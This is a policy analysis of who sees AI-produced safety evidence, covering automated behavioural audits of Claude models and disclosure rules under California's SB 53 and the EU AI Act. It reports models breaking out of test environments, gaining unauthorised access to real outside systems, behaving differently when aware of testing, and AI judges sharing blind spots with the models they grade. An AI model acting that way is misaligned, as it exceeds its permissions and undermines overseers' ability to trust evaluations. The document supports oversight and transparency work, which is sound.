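# Confidential regulator access and public reporting of safety evidence produced by AI

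## What AI-produced safety evidence contains and who might see it

AI-produced safety evidence is any test result, audit, grading or risk judgment about an AI system that the same system or another AI system generated in whole or in part. Developers of large AI models have come to depend on it because their models write and do far more than people have time to review. They put the conclusions in safety reports, and California and the European Union now require some reporting of this kind. Most of the material behind the conclusions stays inside the company. People disagree about whether it should also go to the public, to officials under a duty of confidence, or to outside evaluators whom the developer picks.

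One example of such evidence is a September 2026 audit of a new model that the AI company Anthropic released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report of the kind developers publish with a new model, runs to more than 200 pages and includes what the company calls an automated behavioral audit. An investigator model takes one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, and tries to get the model under test (the target) to behave badly. It can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, give the target access to a real but isolated computer, and rewind to try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then reads the session and scores the target on several dozen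 dimensions, from flattery to attempts to escape a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, and better than its own predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

The audit design allows the investigator, target and judge to be three separate models. Here Mythos 5 was both investigator and judge, and a variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards was a second investigator. At the end, human experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts generated across the whole alignment assessment, which includes the audit, or a few percent at most.

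### The underlying record

Someone who wants to re-check that audit needs the prompts, transcripts, model versions, grading instructions, human checks and analysis code as well as the scores. The parts are easy to see in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source tool for audits of this kind, which includes over 170 ready-made scenario prompts, an auditor, simulated tools and a judge with a fixed scoring guide.

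| Item | What the Mythos 5.1 card contains | What the item itself would let a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The number of scenarios and their general themes | Whether the tests covered a given behaviour, and whether their wording gave the test away |
| Transcripts | Average scores and a few excerpts | Whether the target did what its score implies |
| Model versions and settings | Names of the investigators, the judge and the target | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether a second run gives the same result |
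| Grading instructions | A short definition of each dimension | What counted as a failure, and whether another grader would agree |
| Human checks | A rough count of transcripts read | How often people disagreed with the judge |
| Analysis code | A note on how the scores were averaged | Whether the averages and error bars follow from the scores |

Incorrectly recorded test settings have already caused a published error that nobody could have caught from the percentages alone. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Claude's resistance to hijacking, found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had in fact used the model's extended reasoning, because a default had changed and nobody had set it back.

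Grading instructions matter more when the behaviour being graded is vaguely defined. Anthropic defines reckless tool use as consequential action that goes beyond the user's request and "could cause hard-to-reverse side effects". Two careful graders could disagree on many transcripts about whether an action "could" cause such effects, and a reader would need the judge's full instructions to know how broadly the judge applied the word.

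How transcripts are chosen for human review matters as much as how many are reviewed. Anthropic said that the judges in Petri, the open-source toolbox from which Meridian Labs' version descends, pass the most concerning transcripts to people. Reviewers who see only those transcripts will catch the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled transcripts "by a variety of means", which is better, but the card doesn't break down those means or report how often reviewers disagreed with the judge.

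Supporters of openness also withhold parts of the record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a methodology appendix with its investigation of an OpenAI security incident but did not publish its prompts or code.

### Why a summary hides more here

The same system card also includes some ordinary tests. In one, attackers plant malicious instructions on web pages, and a small program checks whether the model obeyed them. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 obeyed in 29 of 1,100 attempts. Readers can dispute whether the attacks were hard enough, but it is clear what counts as a failure, and the program can detect one without making a judgment. Scores from the behavioural audit, by contrast, rest entirely on a judge model's judgment. Anthropic warns that their absolute values are often difficult to interpret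 and that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

The judge may also share faults with the model it is grading. The effect is easiest to see with quiz questions. Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks another model's answers against its own. The accuracy it reports is simply the rate at which the two agree, and its error comes to:

inflation = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong)

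Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model answers 60 correctly. They make the same mistake on 10 questions, and the model is right on 5 that the judge gets wrong. The judge will report a score of 65 for the model, because it marks the 10 shared mistakes as correct. If they had never made the same mistake, it would have reported 55. A reader who sees only the 65 can't tell how much of it comes from shared error.

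*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models as judges against known answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, and underrated models more accurate than itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap, corrected for chance, and found that the mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

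It is uncertain how much of this applies to the Mythos 5.1 audit, because recklessness has no answer key like the one for quiz questions. The judge was also older and probably weaker than the target, and in the quiz setting such a judge marks harshly rather than leniently. But the mechanism doesn't depend on quizzes. If the judge and target both fail to identify an action as dangerous, the target takes it, the judge passes it, and the score shows no problem.

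Anthropic does test for a narrower problem, which is whether a grader is more lenient towards transcripts it believes Claude wrote. The grader scores transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and is told in one condition that Claude wrote them and in the other that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude wrote them, the first clear bias of this kind since Claude Opus 4.7. The difference is tiny, and Mythos 5.1 wasn't the judge in its own audit. But because the test compares the grader with itself, it misses any fault that the grader overlooks under both labels.

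The target model may also notice that it is being tested. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity look for this, and a judge score the findings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's scale, a 6 means that awareness of the test connects to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in what direction. An outsider with the transcripts could at least compare the 43% with the rest.

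### Where developers rely on it

The audit is a fixture by now. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic made heavier use of AI in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests to see whether Claude had done anything similar. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while assembling files to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web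 addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further case as serious.

That last finding is reassuring only as far as one trusts the filter that set aside 98% of the transcripts and a Claude model's reading of the other 2%. The prospect of an outsider seeing the files also brought the fourth case to light before METR had read anything.

Few safety reports are produced entirely by AI, and the Mythos 5.1 card is not one of them. It also covers trials that people ran, and people make the final decision on risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a review of the November system card, which again includes the automated audit. Mowshowitz argues that the final decision comes down to "vibes", meaning that staff collect a lot of data and then decide by feel, though he thinks they mostly decide well. A reader with the whole AI-produced record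 would therefore still lack part of the reasoning.

### Who might see it

Company staff can see nearly everything. What everyone else gets varies a great deal, even within one group.

For Mythos 5.1, the outside evaluator METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one member of an Anthropic team, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary without pay, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR assessed the model's skill at AI research, so its work did not re-check the behavioural audit. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from model access and "some information provided by Anthropic". It refers readers to a separate assessment, made with much more internal information, for its broader view.

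Regulators receive what companies must report by law or agree to report under a voluntary code. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives confidential risk summaries and incident reports. In Europe, the recipient is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Next Web observed in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) that reporting duties begin only when the company knows there is something to report, and that in this case finding out took from January to August.

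A government body can also run its own tests, in which case it doesn't have to ask the developer for the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published first, in August, and it and Anthropic each published an investigation in October.

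Legislators set the disclosure duties, usually without seeing the record themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

The public includes customers, journalists, academics, rival developers and people looking for ways to misuse a model. They mostly have access only to the published report, and some of them study it closely. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

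### Redaction, omission and summary

Evidence can go missing from a published report in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

Redaction is the removal of a passage from a published document, whether or not the gap is marked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risk that also includes a review by Claude, has an internal version and a redacted public version. A developer can partly offset the loss to readers with a redaction statement, in which it discloses that material was removed, explains why, and states whether the conclusions depend on it.

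Omissions are harder to deal with because they leave no visible gap, so only someone with access to the underlying record can find them. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with what staff were saying. The model wrote that the draft was accurate, but that staff had grouped one reported sandbox incident with two other observations that the draft did not describe individually. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations, and that neither was as concerning as the reported incident. That may well be true, but without the review, readers would have had no reason to ask about them. A redaction statement would not have helped, since nothing had been cut.

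A summary leaves out detail, for example by reducing 4,100 sessions to one average. Readers know this, but they can't tell whether a different summary of the same sessions would have given them another impression. To test that, somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts.

There are three positions in the debate over who should see the evidence. Cotra and others want developers and evaluators to publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view. A second group would let developers redact sensitive material, as long as outside evaluators can see what was redacted and report what they find. A third proposal is to give officials the full record in confidence and the public a summary.

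## What California's SB 53 publishes, redacts and keeps confidential

California law already makes some safety evidence public and sends some to officials in confidence, though officials get far less than the full record. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to send risk summaries and incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its lists of required contents don't include whether a person or a model produced the evidence, so a developer can comply without mentioning that an AI did the grading.

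The law applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Of the dozens of dimensions in Anthropic's behavioural audit, attempts to escape a sandbox plainly bear on that definition, but flattery doesn't.

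| Document | Who gets it | When | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and risks from internal use |
| Transparency report | The public | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts such as intended uses; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
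| Internal-use summary | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved |

A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which describes its methods. Any evidence appears in the transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contains much more than the law requires. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a developer could probably summarize an audit of thousands of sessions in one paragraph. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, acknowledges that the bill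 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

### The confidential summaries

Large developers must send Cal OES their internal-use summaries every three months by default, but can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't require a summary to cover methods, error rates or limitations, or to identify who or what made the assessment. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES web page through which developers file, repeats the statutory sentence on summaries and adds no guidance on their contents.

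The law also leaves "internal use" undefined. The phrase seems to include models working inside the company, such as by writing code or checking other models, because SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal-use risks that include a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal commentary, suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model, but this narrower reading fits the text less well. On the broader reading, Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1 was internal use. If Anthropic assessed whether a compromised judge could contribute to a catastrophe, it would have to give Cal OES a summary of the assessment.

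SB 53 gives officials, including those at Cal OES, no right to see the full assessment behind a summary, or the transcripts and grading instructions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the law's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but that power is hard to find in the law's text. An official who doubts a summary can ask for more, but the developer can refuse without breaking SB 53. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, could seek documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

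Incident reports are confidential too, and the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. Breaking into an outside organisation's systems, as Claude did during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, doesn't by itself meet either description. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

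### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

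SB 53 sets a strict standard by allowing only "necessary" redactions, but the developer decides what is necessary. No official approves redactions in advance, and the law gives neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General a specific right to request the unredacted text. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to say whether its conclusions depend on the redacted text, which is what a reader of a redaction statement would most want to know.

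The redaction clause does not cover omissions. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave an awkward test out of the summary instead of redacting it, and then has no redaction to describe or justify. The five-year retention rule has the same weakness, because it covers redacted text but not the transcripts, prompts and analysis code behind a published score.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still thought the clause too strict. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, they argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing confidential information, instead of having to justify each redaction.

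### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret". A California court would probably turn to the definition in the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under that Act, the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because it isn't generally known to the public or to others who could profit from disclosing or using it. Its owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

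A grading prompt has the best chance of qualifying as a trade secret. Staff may have spent months refining its instructions on what a judge model should count as sabotage, and a rival could avoid that work by copying them. If the company also restricts access to the prompt, it appears to meet both parts of the trade secret test. But the claim covers only what is actually secret. Meridian Labs publishes the scoring guide in its version of Petri, so a developer that adapted it could protect its own additions but not the borrowed text. A developer might also worry that future models will learn the prompt from the internet and behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested. That worry is reasonable, but the developer should give public safety as the ground for it in the redaction statement.

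Some passages in a transcript may qualify as trade secrets even if others do not. A confidential system prompt, details of internal tools, or the model's full reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model, may well qualify. A passage showing the model deleting a user's files against instructions is less likely to, because a competitor would learn little from it that it could sell or build on. Since the law permits only necessary redactions, a developer with a trade secret in the system prompt should remove the prompt and leave in the passage about the deleted files.

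Failure rates are the hardest to defend as trade secrets. A rival can't build a better model from knowing that a company's model helps with a prohibited weapons request in 3% of attempts. The company might argue that the number has value while secret because customers could leave if they knew it, and the reference to information not known "to the public" gives that argument some support. But accepting it would turn almost any product defect into a trade secret, and would be hard to reconcile with a law that requires developers to summarise their results. Developers also routinely publish such rates, as Anthropic did for hijacking attempts on Fable 5.1. A company would have a stronger case for withholding a detailed table of failures by training method, because it could show a rival which methods work. It might also have a stronger case for withholding a list of the exact requests that got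 past the safeguards, but public safety would be a better ground for that redaction.

### Who may see what Cal OES receives

The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents held by state agencies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports of internal-use assessments and reports from employees who raise concerns. The exemption covers each report as a whole, so agencies have no duty to release the harmless parts. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and the Legislature's justification was that releasing the reports could endanger the public or hamper efforts to deal with an incident. That is surely true of some reports, but the exemption also covers a summary stating that a developer found no significant risk.

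Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Foreign regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, aren't on the list of recipients.

SB 53's sharing clause doesn't include internal-use summaries. The law doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES to share them, but it requires the office to restrict reports on internal use to personnel "with a specific need to know". The cautious reading is that the summaries stay inside Cal OES, so legislators may never see them, even though the law's findings present reporting as a way to alert policymakers to serious risks.

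From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. SB 53 requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many there are.

### False statements and penalties

The main legal check on what a developer leaves out is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it should also cover what a developer tells Cal OES. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

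That exception matters a great deal for safety evidence produced by AI. Suppose a developer reports that a model is safe because an AI judge passed thousands of sessions, and the judge later turns out to share a blind spot with the model it graded. The developer sincerely believed the score, but whether that belief was reasonable would depend on how many transcripts people had read, how they had chosen them and how often they had disagreed with the judge. The Attorney General would need the underlying record to argue that the belief was unreasonable, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep it.

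Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. They apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

Employees may be the most likely source of a case. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from reporting a violation, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or federal authorities, or punish them for doing so. A covered employee who knows about an omitted test could report it. Outside testers don't have the same protection. An earlier draft covered contractors and banned contracts that stopped outside assessors from going to the authorities,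 but the final law includes neither provision.

### How publication became a confidential summary

In the summer of 2025, the bill would have given the public much more information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a draft that required developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule that each developer would set in days. The draft also required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and to disclose any limits they had placed on outside evaluators. Committee amendments added a requirement to explain why the evidence supported the conclusions. To describe the reproducibility of an AI-run audit honestly, a developer would have had to address whether the prompts, the judge and its instructions were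 available.

By September, internal-use assessments had moved to the confidential channel. The September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In July, the committee had argued that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for them. In September, it repeated the point about early risks, but its explanation no longer mentioned the public.

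Security is a good reason to withhold some passages of an internal-use assessment, which may describe an unreleased model or weaknesses in the company's own monitoring. The opposing trade groups warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might get hold of even the confidential summaries. But the July draft already allowed developers to redact passages for cybersecurity or public safety, so these security concerns don't justify withholding the whole document from the public.

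Legislators also removed the third-party audit. The July amendments would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. A short summary would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students grading their own exams. Successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) indicate that legislators cut the audit one draft before they moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to Cal OES.

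The auditor would have had access to any materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might have included transcripts and grading instructions, but wouldn't have tested whether a developer's safety conclusions were correct. Under the enacted law, nobody outside the company has a comparable right of access.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first tougher than SB 53 in some respects. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it didn't require a transparency report for each released model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. AEI's *Regulating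 the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

### What California has set up since

Developers submit internal-use summaries and incident reports to Cal OES through a secure portal run by its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can also report incidents there. Cal OES's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027, so as of December 2026 the law has not required it to publish anything about what it has received.

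Newsom has since returned to outside verification. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, notes that he had just signed legislation to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and to regulate AI auditors. In November, his administration's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for standards set by the state, wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Mandatory testing would go well beyond the audit that legislators cut in 2025, because outsiders would examine the models themselves as well as the developer's compliance with its own rules. It is only a recommendation for now, and SB 53 still entitles officials to a summary.

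## What the EU AI Act gives the AI Office and what reaches the public

EU law entitles officials to far more of the safety evidence than California law does, but it guarantees the public less. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on providers of those with "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

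*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, including the results of its evaluations, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model has systemic risk. Every provider must also publish a summary, but it only has to cover the content used for training.

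*Article 55* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties, none of which requires them to publish anything. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model against security breaches.

Most of the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers may use it to show that they comply with the Act until a formal European standard exists, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Providers that don't sign must satisfy the Commission another way.

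### What goes into a Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describe how the company ran and scored each test, whereas SB 53 requires only summaries.

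Much of Anthropic's behavioural audit would probably count as relevant. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which may arise from deception or misalignment. Anthropic must describe the scoring, so it would have to explain that a model did the scoring. The Code also requires a description of each model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so a current report on Mythos 5 should mention its use as a judge. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, but the Code requires companies to give this description only to the AI Office.

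A description of the scoring may omit the judge's instructions. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and one way to show this is to give the AI Office the data and code. Another is successful peer review, so a signatory could meet the requirement without handing over the underlying record.

The Code is more specific about raw outputs. Signatories must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Random samples are especially useful when a model does the grading, because they can turn up failures that the judge missed. But five is very few. If the judge wrongly passes a fraction f of all sessions, the chance that n random sessions include at least one of those mistakes is:

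chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a judge wrongly passes 2% of sessions, five samples have about a 10% chance of including a mistake. Officials would need about 150 samples to reach 95%, and someone would still have to read them closely enough to notice the mistake. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared, so five would be roughly 0.1% of them. The signatory draws the samples itself, and the Code allows a sample to be a single completion, meaning one output from the model, which may reveal little about a session containing dozens of conversations.

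The AI Office can fix much of this by asking for more, since signatories must then supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples, but it may not have enough staff to read them.

Officials may also see the evidence only after customers have started using the model. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the signatory's reasons for going ahead, but it need not include the evaluation results or samples behind them.

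Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds. Discovering that an AI judge had missed a class of failures should count as such grounds. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due for release in less than a month.

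California does go further in one respect, because SB 53 requires summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models. The Code ties Model Reports to a model's release, so a model that a company uses only internally would generally not need one. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the released model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

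Incident reporting is also broader and faster than in California. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. They must later explain the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would fit these categories more easily than SB 53's, but here too the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

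### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, it must not outscore the earlier model on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. Few new flagship models will meet that condition. The second exception applies if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

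The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, but the company chooses them and explains its choice to the AI Office. The company must give them adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis as well as testing. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1.

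These evaluators run their own tests. The Code doesn't require them to re-read the developer's transcripts or check its AI judge, so a company could meet this requirement without anyone outside the company re-examining the automated audit.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find, and may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This could do more for the public than the Code's publication measure, because outsiders can report results that the company would rather leave out, although they don't get access to the company's evidence about the model.

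### What signatories have to publish

Signatories must publish a version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The published version can be "summarised" and needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Signatories may remove material to avoid undermining their safeguards or "to protect sensitive commercial information".

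The opening condition leaves the company a lot of discretion. The company could argue that publishing isn't necessary because its own staff, the outside evaluators and the AI Office have everything they need to assess the risk. Others could argue that some publication is nearly always necessary because independent scientists often find mistakes that companies and officials miss. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of that purpose. But "necessary" is a stricter test than "useful", and the company is the first to decide whether publication meets it.

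The grounds for removal are loose as well. Commercial information, such as a customer list, can be sensitive without being a trade secret, and a company might claim that an embarrassing failure rate is sensitive too. California's SB 53 allows redactions only where necessary on listed grounds and requires the developer to describe them. The Code has no such rule for the public version, so a signatory can remove a passage without marking or explaining the cut. The Code also sets no deadline for publication, whereas SB 53 requires a transparency report on or before release.

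A signatory that published very little would also be hard to punish. The duty to publish comes from the Code, not from Articles 53 or 55, so the immediate effect would be to weaken the signatory's claim to have followed the Code. Those two articles do not require a provider that never signed to publish safety results.

The European system has one safeguard against misleading redactions. The AI Office must get the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. An official can therefore compare it with the published version to see what the company removed, which SB 53 gives nobody in California a specific right to do. But the Code doesn't require anyone to make that comparison or tell the public the result.

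### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The AI Office can't freely publish what it receives. The confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission and everyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but anyone re-checking an old audit might then depend on the developer's copy.

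Article 78 doesn't prevent the Commission or national authorities from issuing warnings, and it lets them exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements. SB 53 has no provision for such exchanges, so EU regulators might be able to share information with California more easily than California can share it with them.

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The test is close to California's and gives similar results for most safety evidence. Maienza notes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that the competitive edge of AI systems often lies in how developers train them. This justifies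 protecting training methods but is a poor reason to hide a transcript of a model misbehaving.

Failure rates are again the difficult case. The directive's preamble suggests that information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. A developer could say that about almost any bad test result. The developer may not need that argument, though, because Article 78 also protects "confidential business information", a looser category that the Act doesn't define. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could impede transparency under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems by claiming basic functions as trade secrets. The same tactic would work at least as well here.

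### What the Commission can demand

The Commission, which acts through the AI Office, can request more than the Code provides. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That should cover transcripts, judge instructions and records of human checks if the Commission can explain why it needs them. Article 91 is the clearest legal route to the underlying record in either jurisdiction.

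If that information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

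The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. That would help with AI-produced evidence, since officials could re-run an audit with a judge of their own choosing without the company watching. When selecting experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically rule them out.

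The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for companies that refuse at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies can also be fined for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", even if they were only negligent. The word "incomplete" could cover an omission that SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements might miss. But the clause seems to apply to answers to formal requests, so a company may not be liable for an omission from a Model Report until the Commission has asked for the information.

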